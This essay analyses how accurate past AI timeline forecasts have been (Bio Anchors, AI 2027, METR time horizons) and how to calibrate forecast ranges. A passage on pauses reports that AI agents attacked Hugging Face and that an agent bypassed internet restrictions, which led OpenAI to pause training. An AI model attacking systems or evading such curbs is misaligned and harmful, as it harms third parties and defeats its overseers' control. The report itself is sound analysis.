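Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The middle of Cotra's distribution was roughly a trillion times higher. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that constant rate, it would grow a trillion-fold in about 22 years and reach the middle of her distribution around 2042. Cotra assumed that spending would grow more slowly once training runs cost a noticeable share of national income, and her median was around 2050.

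The strangest anchors hardly affected that date. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the human-brain anchor with tasks of hours to days barely changes the result.

### The error in algorithmic progress

By 2025 Epoch AI had measured how fast the inputs were growing. Effective compute was rising 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in computing power with 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had forecast total growth of 3.6-fold a year, including algorithmic progress. She had come close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to improve by only 30% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that one input accounts for about three-quarters of the error in total growth.

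Cotra based her estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that doesn't exist yet. An improvement of 30% a year means the computation needed halves about every 32 months, while Epoch's figure means it halves in less than eight months.

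If Cotra had used the paper's rate without adjusting it, about 70% of her error in algorithmic progress would have remained. The main problem was the choice of task, matching the 2012 classifier, which was easy by 2020. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the available improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

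Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out this weakness before the new data arrived, arguing that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress and the time for computing prices to halve. In the formula above, all the spread comes from R, because C(t) is one fixed curve.

In a simplified calculation with a gap of twelve powers of ten and Cotra's other growth rates held constant, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year moves the crossing from about 2042 to 2033. A model that drew the rate of algorithmic progress from a range including both values would have given early dates much more weight. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median of more recent forecasts. She let readers change the inputs, but changing an input by hand doesn't widen the published distribution.

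### What the miss shows

Alexander thinks that Cotra correctly expected progress to come mostly from more effective compute, and that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast close to current ones. He concludes that one bad input can make a good model fail, and that forecasters should respond by studying the inputs more carefully rather than giving up on models.

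The recalculation he relies on, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025), gives a more complicated answer. It updates Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Bio Anchors and originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | Around 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
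| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over aggressive (2026), central (2027–28) and conservative (2035) scenarios | 2030 |

Crox lowered the requirement because he estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he said this was hard to ground empirically. That estimate moves the date more than the measured growth rates do, so faster growth alone doesn't explain why the updated model points to 2030. Crox also put the model's original growth rate at about 2.5-fold a year, while Alexander put it at 3.6-fold. With Crox's figure and the same 30% for algorithms, algorithmic progress explains only about half of the error in growth.

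Some critics reject the biological anchors method entirely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that it couldn't be used to estimate how much computation AI needs, and that new methods would make the calculation obsolete. If deep learning looked too slow, he reasoned, researchers would find something faster before 2050. Alexander accepts that this was a good reason to expect AI sooner, but says no such change of method has happened. Other critics say reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when they respond, raised capabilities without the hundredfold increases in training computation that had separated earlier generations of GPT models. Alexander replies that the effect is too small to matter over twelve powers of ten.

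The critics also object to the way the extreme anchors cancel out. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems probably have little to do with the difficulty of building AI. The critics argue that an anchor like this should make people trust the method's other anchors less, even when the average looks reasonable.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism that has held up well. He thought the elaborate model depended mostly on one or two parameters, and he noted how little work had gone into its treatment of algorithmic progress. But he wrongly identified Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the main weakness.

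Transformative AI has not arrived, so both sides in this dispute compare Bio Anchors with newer forecasts. The supposed 20-year error in its date is therefore a disagreement between forecasts, although its error in yearly growth has been measured. The estimate of the requirement, R, remains untested. Kokotajlo has said that replacing Cotra's distribution for R with his own, and changing nothing else, would give a median of about 2030. If transformative AI arrives around then, the date alone won't show whether Cotra was mostly wrong about growth, the requirement, or both.

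### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its forecasters could compare the pace of events with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

The pace varied greatly between measures. SWE-bench Verified scores rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with two months in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and computing power grew mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run.

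METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation where a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error. Both comparisons use the same AI results, so a forecaster's score can depend heavily on which version of the forecast people grade.

AI also sped up research and development much less than the scenario predicted, in large part because the scenario's starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

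The overall figure of 65% is an average across categories. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concern computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred 65% because they consider computing power a less central measure of AI progress.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had dropped old predictions about computing power and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up. The largest remaining miss was public concern about AI, which hardly changed in the survey the group used. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this.

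A pace below 100% isn't entirely a forecast error, because by the time the scenario's creators published it, they expected slower progress than it described. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, according to AXRP's *50* (2026), but by April 2025 his median was a year later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Counting from April 2025, the scenario reached that milestone in 23 months, while Lifland expected it to take about five years, which is less than 40% of the scenario's average pace. By that rough standard, progress was faster than Lifland expected.

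### Benchmarks and real-world effects

A common view is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's effects on the world. Open Philanthropy (2023) found some support for this in Metaculus forecasts. On the 69 of 111 AI progress questions that had resolved, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. The evidence on real-world effects was thin because many of the computing questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work.

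Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, fits the same pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than he had predicted, but the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. However, the scenario is famous partly because so much of it came true, and nobody has graded a representative sample of scenarios from 2021.

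The results for 2025 don't fit the pattern. The AI Digest's forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and they underestimated revenue the most. They started from an old revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the true figure, the two- to threefold growth that many of them expected would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Cotra came third in the survey, yet on her blog Planned Obsolescence she described the same combination of errors, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

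The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its AI models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

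Forecast errors about AI's "real-world effects" therefore don't all run in one direction. Paying customers adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, while public concern barely rose. In other areas, AI remains limited. For example, *Hurtling through 2026*, which checks earlier predictions about what AI agents wouldn't be able to do in 2026, found no sign that they could organise a typical wedding for 100 guests on their own.

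The direction of a miss also depends on who made the forecast. Superforecasters in 2022 expected slow progress and underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, while *AI 2027* described very fast progress and overestimated scores on SWE-bench. Forecasters can't correct a new forecast by assuming that AI always progresses faster than predicted, because different groups may have erred in opposite directions.

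### What the record can't tell us

The table's 18 rows amount to far fewer than 18 independent observations, because better language models raised both MATH and MMLU scores in the same year, and all the AI Digest questions resolved on the same date.

The outcomes themselves are sometimes uncertain, and measurement alone can produce a few points of error. Epoch AI first recorded the 2025 result on OSWorld as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The benchmark's designers had also changed most of its tasks during the year. On FrontierMath, forecasters saw a starting score of about 24% from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch measured about 19% for the same AI model.

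Most of the forecasts were for no more than three years ahead. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that Metaculus was less accurate at about two years than at less than one, but this is little evidence of how accurate forecasts are 20 years ahead. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so the short-range results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

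Nobody can yet calculate the full error of a forecast for human-level AI, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. If a forecast date has passed, the forecast was too early by at least the time since then. Moravec's forecast was too early by at least 16 years, and that minimum is still growing. A forecast that is too late can't be proven wrong until human-level AI arrives, so every date proven wrong before then will have been too early. This could make forecasters look more prone to premature predictions than they are.

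On one of the tournament's questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. The outcome will provide a little evidence in 2030 about how accurate these forecasts were.

### Learning from revisions

While the outcome is unknown, forecasters can at least study how forecasts change. If someone's probabilities are coherent, they can't expect to raise a particular probability next month, because they should then raise it today. In symbols, if pₜ is the probability at time t that AI reaches a milestone by a fixed date, then

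E[pₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = pₜ

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak. Moving to 55% on strong evidence and 25% on weak evidence is consistent with that forecast, because the two average 40%. If the forecaster would instead move to 55% or 45%, the average is 50%, so the forecast should already be 50%.

This rule doesn't apply exactly to medians, the figure most forecasters publish. Suppose the median is ten years away and AGI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year. There is then a 93% chance that a year passes without AGI and the median moves one year later. The forecaster should expect this small delay, because it is balanced by a 7% chance that AGI arrives that year, much earlier than the median.

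Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published unusually long histories of their median AGI forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some of the early figures are rough reconstructions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
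| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his median earlier four times and then later four times. Lifland moved his earlier five times and then later twice, not counting his last change, which may only reflect rounding. In 11 of 13 cases, a change went in the same direction as the one before it. If the direction of each change were an independent coin flip, there would be 11 or more matches only about 1% of the time.

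That is some evidence that both forecasters adjusted too slowly, taking several steps to reach a view that the evidence already supported. The 1% overstates the strength of this evidence, because the two work together and respond to the same news. Passing time also explains some of the later dates, but probably not all of them. Kokotajlo's median moved more than three years later during 2025, whereas a year without AGI would add only one year in the example above. His dates moved earlier again in early 2026, so anyone who had expected further delays would have been wrong.

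In AI Impacts' surveys, the combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every round since the first in 2016. This could mean researchers have been slow to adjust, but three changes are too few to rule out chance, and different people answered each time.

Revisions also give a rough minimum for how wrong old forecasts were. If M₁ is an old forecast of the average arrival date, M₂ a newer one and T the actual date, then

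T − M₁ = (T − M₂) + (M₂ − M₁)

Old forecasts have typical errors at least as large as the typical revision, if the newer forecasts use all the available evidence well. The newer forecast's remaining error is then uncorrelated with the revision, so the variance of the old forecast's error is the sum of their variances. Cotra moved her median from around 2050 to 2040 within two years, and AI Impacts' date moved 18 years between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Two examples can't establish a typical revision, but they suggest that an error range of only a few years would have been far too narrow for forecasts looking decades ahead.

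If people overreact to news, however, their revisions exaggerate the errors. Forecasters can test for this by adding up the squared changes in the probability of arrival by a fixed date. For a coherent forecaster who starts at p₀, the expected total by the time the question resolves is p₀(1 − p₀), or 0.25 for a starting probability of 50%. Someone who goes from 50% to 30%, then to 70% and back to 30% already has a total of 0.36. A single total that high could be chance, but an average that high over many questions would indicate overreaction. The published histories consist mostly of medians, so nobody can run this test on them. The test would also miss a forecaster who gives the same wrong probability every year, because that person makes no revisions.

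## Whether past errors tell us about future ones

An error range built from past forecasts requires a stable error distribution, which means that at each lead time the next error is as likely to be large or small, too high or too low, as the earlier ones were. Statisticians call this stationarity. The argument for using past errors makes three assumptions:

1. The process that produced the past errors will continue.
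2. The past forecasts are a fair sample of the kind of forecast people are making now.
3. The quantity means the same thing in the old forecasts and the new one.

If all three hold, an 80% range will contain about 80% of outcomes. If one fails, the range can be far too narrow, and the past data won't show it. Suppose errors follow a bell curve. If future errors are typically twice as large as past ones, an 80% range will contain only 48% of outcomes. If the errors keep the same spread but the forecasts become too low by one standard deviation on average, the range will contain 60%.

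### Weather as the favourable case

Weather forecasting comes close to meeting these assumptions. The atmosphere obeys the same physical laws every year, and forecasts keep missing for the same reasons, such as imprecise measurements and coarse model grids. Forecasters can check their predictions within days, so they have thousands of recent errors to learn from. A storm's position means the same thing in 2026 as in 2006. The National Hurricane Center uses a five-year window, so old errors soon drop out.

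Even so, hurricane errors aren't perfectly stable, because forecasting improves. The middle of the five-year window is three years before the season it is used for, so if errors shrink by 4% a year, the circles will be about 13% too wide. Circles that are too wide are fairly harmless, but if forecasts started getting worse, for example because satellites failed, the circles would be too narrow, which is dangerous.

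Rare storms are a bigger problem, because even a large record of errors from ordinary storms is a poor guide to them. Forecasters hadn't expected anything like Hurricane Otis, which strengthened from a tropical storm to the highest hurricane category in about a day before striking Acapulco in October 2023.

### One set of results, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR estimated how quickly the time horizon was doubling over three periods. Each estimate assumes steady exponential growth, and only the starting date differs. The table also shows estimates from METR's older, smaller set of tasks, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last two columns use the newer estimates and start from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a work-month.

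| Data used | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Time for 3.8 doublings | Work-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 16 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

With the newer tasks, the interval for the period since 2023 excludes the estimates from both of the other periods. A forecaster who took 107 to 161 days as the full uncertainty in the doubling time would expect the 3.8 doublings to take 13 to 20 months. They would therefore rule out the dates they would get by including four more years of data or leaving out one year.

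METR's interval is a valid measure of how much the estimate might change if METR had used a different set of tasks, but it doesn't allow for a change in the speed of progress. Comparing the three periods doesn't formally test for such a change, because the periods share many of the same AI models. The result also depends on the tasks. With the older set, the interval for the period since 2023 includes 196 days but still excludes the estimate for the period since 2024.

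Later results provide a cleaner test. The paper that introduced the time horizon emphasized a doubling time of about seven months, which implied a work-month horizon in 2030. According to METR's note on the measure's limitations, the horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper's publication, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced only 2.4-fold growth.

### Real breaks and apparent ones

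Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate of progress, in April 2024, when growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It finds a similar but smaller change in METR's horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. A forecaster who extended the old trend from the best score in April 2024, about 127, would have expected about 140 by November 2025. The best score that month was 154, according to the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and a model had already passed 140 in December 2024.

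Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more strictly. It fits eight types of curve to the results available up to a certain date, measures how well each curve predicts the next six months, then adds one more result and repeats the procedure. It does this for the Epoch index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not show whether it was sudden.

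A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. The benchmark allows AI models only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't focused on training for such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break in the trend.

Some of the measured acceleration may come from the choice of starting point. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024, the best score on the Epoch index rose by less than 1.5 points, so starting the "before" period with GPT-4 would give a much larger speed-up than Epoch AI found. The figure of 8 points a year relies on results going back to 2021, and Epoch AI advises caution with index values from before 2023.

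The way horizons are measured can also distort a trend, because horizons should grow unusually quickly through the flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 57 minutes in February 2025. Horizons therefore doubled about every 80 days, and much of that growth fell within the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, entirely above the flat stretch, they doubled about every 113 days. These two-point estimates are rough, and reasoning models arrived during the same months. Still, the estimates suggest that the flat stretch made the 89-day doubling time too short, and that progress above it was still much faster than one doubling every 196 days.

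A total can grow at an increasing rate even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026) shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If a company with 10% of the revenue grows tenfold a year and the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

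The same can happen with a chart of the best AI scores. If one company starts behind but improves faster, the chart shows the slower company's scores until the faster one overtakes it, and then the line bends upward. A forecaster who had tracked each company separately could have predicted the bend, but one who had only the record scores would have counted it as a forecast error.

### Limits, feedback and pauses

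Several things could change the rate of progress, including a limit on inputs. Computing power for the largest training runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 600. At some point companies will run short of money, electricity or chips. AI forecasters have not yet seen this happen, so their past errors don't reflect it. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in this and had changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times.

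AI's help with its own development has the opposite effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also considered new staff, new data and a research breakthrough, among other explanations. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

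This is the most direct evidence so far that the process behind past errors is changing, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up may also look large because progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, and it depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate.

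After a single jump in progress, a forecast that used the old rate would stay behind by a fixed amount. If progress instead continued at 1.9 times the old rate, the forecast would fall behind by another 0.9 years' worth of old progress every year. If the acceleration compounded, the error would grow faster still. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't use past forecast errors to estimate how likely that is, because nearly all of them come from years when AI contributed little to AI research.

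AI forecasts can also be wrong because companies and governments react by slowing AI down, whereas a hurricane's course doesn't depend on how people respond to the forecast. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

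Security incidents, not forecasts, prompted those pauses. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. That call was a judgment about where AI is heading. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

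A two-week pause at one company hardly matters for a forecast that looks years ahead, but longer pauses across the industry would. If six-month pauses happened at random, 0.3 times a year on average (an invented figure), three years of research would be delayed by 5.4 months on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7 months. If the forecast already had a standard deviation of 12 months from other causes, the pauses would increase it only to 13.3 months. Their main effect would be to make forecasts that ignored them 5.4 months too early on average.

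Pauses are also more likely when AI is advancing quickly, so they would delay the earliest arrivals the most. A range based on errors from years without pauses will therefore put too much probability on early dates. Forecasters who assume no slowdown avoid this problem, but their forecasts are harder to check.

### Unrepresentative tests and changing measures

Most AI forecasts with known outcomes are about benchmark scores at most three years ahead, and a computer can grade most of the tasks in those benchmarks. Forecasts of when AI will transform research or the economy involve work that is harder to grade. Companies train AI heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on those tasks may be unusually fast. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

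In OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the apparent rate of progress depends heavily on the measure chosen. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves like METR's, fitted to the two success rates for each month, put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

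The 80% figures are very rough because they extrapolate far below the range of the data. But they agree with Naam, who found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A forecaster who had measured errors only on METR's benchmark would have no basis for an error range around either horizon on real work.

Forecast errors on a benchmark also have to shrink as scores approach 100%, because there is no room left for a large miss. On a logistic curve, a small error in predicted ability changes the predicted score by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the same error in ability produces a score error about five times as large at 50% as at 95%. If forecasters apply their errors from a nearly saturated benchmark to its harder replacement, their range will be far too narrow.

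One solution is to forecast progress on a scale that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, without assuming any particular trend over time. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. This lets researchers compare forecasts across many years, but the links are imprecise for early models. GPT-4's 2023 score on the Epoch index has a confidence interval 18 points wide, which is more than a year's progress at the recent rate.

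### The case from other technologies

The strongest reply to all this is that forecast errors can be stable without a physical law behind them. No law of nature makes the price of solar panels fall, and investors, governments and inventors all affect it. Yet Farmer and Lafond found that one formula described forecast errors for 53 technologies reasonably well. They kept several clear trend breaks in their data, so a forecaster who uses their errors already allows for breaks as large and as frequent as those.

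Farmer and Lafond found no strong support for the idea that changing rates of progress make errors grow faster with lead time than their model predicted, though they had considered it very plausible. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of the technologies, and errors still grew with lead time in the same way. In their forecast for solar panels, a large departure from the trend in the early 2000s increased the estimated noise, which widened the range for later years. Partly as a result, they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling by about 10% a year.

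Even biased forecasts can be useful if the bias is stable. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Anyone who had tracked those errors could have corrected the next forecast by tripling it.

Their formula would also have mostly allowed for AI's speed-up. In November 2023 the best AI model, a version of GPT-4, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings. A forecast of one doubling every 196 days would have given only 3.8, a miss of 2.7 doublings. With five years of data, the formula gives an 80% range of plus or minus 3.7 doublings using the straight-line relationship between noise and speed, and plus or minus 2.2 using the curved one. The miss is within the first range but outside the second, though a 90% range from the curved relationship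 would include it. Allowing only for METR's uncertainty about the doubling time since 2019 would have given a range of 3.4 to 4.6 doublings, well short of the actual 6.5.

This is only one case, and the 196-day figure uses some data from after 2023, so someone forecasting at the time would probably have missed by a little more. But it shows that past errors can still be useful when a trend breaks, since the surprise in 2024 and 2025 was fairly ordinary by the standards of other fast-moving technologies.

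DNA sequencing is probably the closest precedent. Its cost started falling much faster around 2008, when laboratories adopted a new generation of machines, much as AI sped up with reasoning models. Computers are another precedent. Engineers have long used them to design better chips, yet transistors and memory still fit Farmer and Lafond's pattern. However, people made most of the important decisions in those industries. If AI took over most AI research, it would affect its own rate of progress in a way that none of the 53 technologies did.

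Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, such as nuclear power, so the forecast errors they measured are of little use for estimating how far forecasts would miss if AI progress stalled. Their results are still a reasonable guide to the errors in AI forecasts of one to three years, as long as people do most of the research. The case for using them is weak for forecasts that extend into a period when research is largely automated.

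### Shorter windows

Forecasters who suspect that the rate of progress has changed can discard older data. Suppose the rate changed two years ago. An average over the past two years contains only the new rate, while an average over the past five gives the old rate three-fifths of the weight. But the two-year average is noisier. By the reasoning behind Farmer and Lafond's formula, it is more accurate than the five-year average only if the change was larger than about 0.9 times the yearly noise.

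Doubling every 89 days instead of every 196 days adds about 2.3 doublings a year. That difference is 1.8 times the noise in the curved fit for a technology that improves as fast as AI, but about equal to the noise in the straight-line fit. The shorter window is therefore clearly better under the curved fit but barely better under the straight-line fit.

A short window also makes the forecast more uncertain. With two years of data, the forecaster has to estimate both the rate and the noise from only two yearly changes. For the same estimated noise, the 80% range for a three-year forecast is 2.5 times as wide as with five years of data. Forecasters who report a narrow range from a short window have usually left out this added uncertainty. And if they choose the window because recent progress looks fast, they will sometimes mistake a lucky year for a new trend.

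### Models that expect breaks

A forecaster can also keep the older data but give the trend a chance of breaking each year. If that chance is 25%, the trend survives three years with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. The forecaster also needs a distribution for the rate after a break. In a simple model, the horizon now doubles three times a year. The first break can come at the start of any year and is equally likely to halve or double that rate, and the model ignores later breaks.

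| Chance of a break each year | Chance the trend survives three years | 80% range after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9 doublings |
| 10% | 73% | 7.5 to 12 doublings |
| 25% | 42% | 4.5 to 18 doublings |

The median is nine doublings in every row, so publishing only the median hides the whole effect. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, 4.5 doublings give less than two work-months, and 18 give more than 1,500 work-years. This range leaves out ordinary noise, which would widen it.

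Forecasters can't estimate the chance of a break in trend precisely from AI's own history. If 2024 was the only break in seven years, the best estimate is one every seven years, but the 95% interval runs from about one every 280 years to four every five years. The chance that a trend survives the next three years could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Forecasters therefore have to base the frequency and size of breaks on other technologies or their own judgment, and a small change in the assumed frequency or size can alter the forecast range more than several years of new data would.

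### Ranges that adjust after a miss

Conformal prediction is a way of turning past errors into a range by counting how many of them were below a certain size. Its usual guarantee requires that the order of the errors doesn't matter, which fails after a trend break. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version that works without this assumption. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the miss rate used to set the next range:

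αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here α is the share of misses the forecaster is willing to accept, and αₜ is the miss rate used for the current range. The value of mₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside that range and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how quickly αₜ adjusts.

Suppose that α and the first αₜ are both 0.2, and γ is 0.05. A miss lowers αₜ to 0.16, so the next range is an 84% range instead of an 80% one. A hit raises αₜ by 0.01, which makes the next range slightly narrower. The adjustments balance when there are four hits for every miss. If a trend break causes a run of misses, the ranges keep widening until they contain enough outcomes again.

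Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target no matter how the errors change. With these settings, the share after T forecasts differs from the 20% target by at most 17/T, which guarantees a difference of no more than five percentage points after 340 forecasts. A weather service that makes one forecast a day would reach 340 in less than a year, but an AI forecaster who makes one a quarter would need 85 years.

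This is a worst-case bound, and the method often adapts sooner. A larger γ would also speed it up but make the ranges erratic. If γ were 0.2, two misses in a row would push the miss rate below zero, and the next range would have to include every possible outcome.

Adaptive intervals also adjust late when outcomes take years to arrive. If a three-year forecast misses because of a break in its first year, the forecaster may not find out for another two years, and by then will have published many more ranges that are too narrow. Adaptive intervals therefore work best for frequent short-range forecasts, such as next quarter's score on the Epoch index or METR's next horizon. They can't calibrate a forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder, because that milestone will arrive only once.

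## Correcting a model's spread before stating a forecast

An ensemble's spread reflects only the uncertainties that its makers chose to vary, but its past errors also reflect the ones they left out. Weather services compare an ensemble's past spreads with its past errors, then adjust today's spread before stating a probability.

The adjustment usually widens the forecast. All the runs share the model's mistakes, such as a coarse grid, so their results can be close together and still be wrong. If the runs have variance S² and the shared mistake has variance b², the expected squared error is about S² + b², but the ensemble's spread reflects only S². Models also forecast conditions over a wide area, while a thermometer records them at one spot. *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, by Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann, checked a year of temperature forecasts for Heathrow Airport from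 an ensemble of 51 runs. The spread was too small by a factor of about 4 on the first day, 2 a day later and 1.2 after that.

### Learning the correction from past errors

In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, turned the ensemble into a bell curve with

mean = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

variance = c + dS²

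where X₁, X₂ and so on are the individual runs. The coefficients a and b correct runs that are regularly too high or too low. As *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (2021) explains, c is the part of the error that has nothing to do with the spread, and d sets how much the spread explains. A forecaster who takes the ensemble's spread at face value is assuming that c is 0 and d is 1. If d is 0, the width comes from past errors alone, as in the hurricane cone.

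The method works as follows:

1. Collect the forecasts and observations from the latest 40 days.
2. Find the coefficients that would have given the best-scoring forecasts on those days. The score adds up Brier scores for every level that the pressure or temperature might exceed.
3. Put today's runs into the two formulas.
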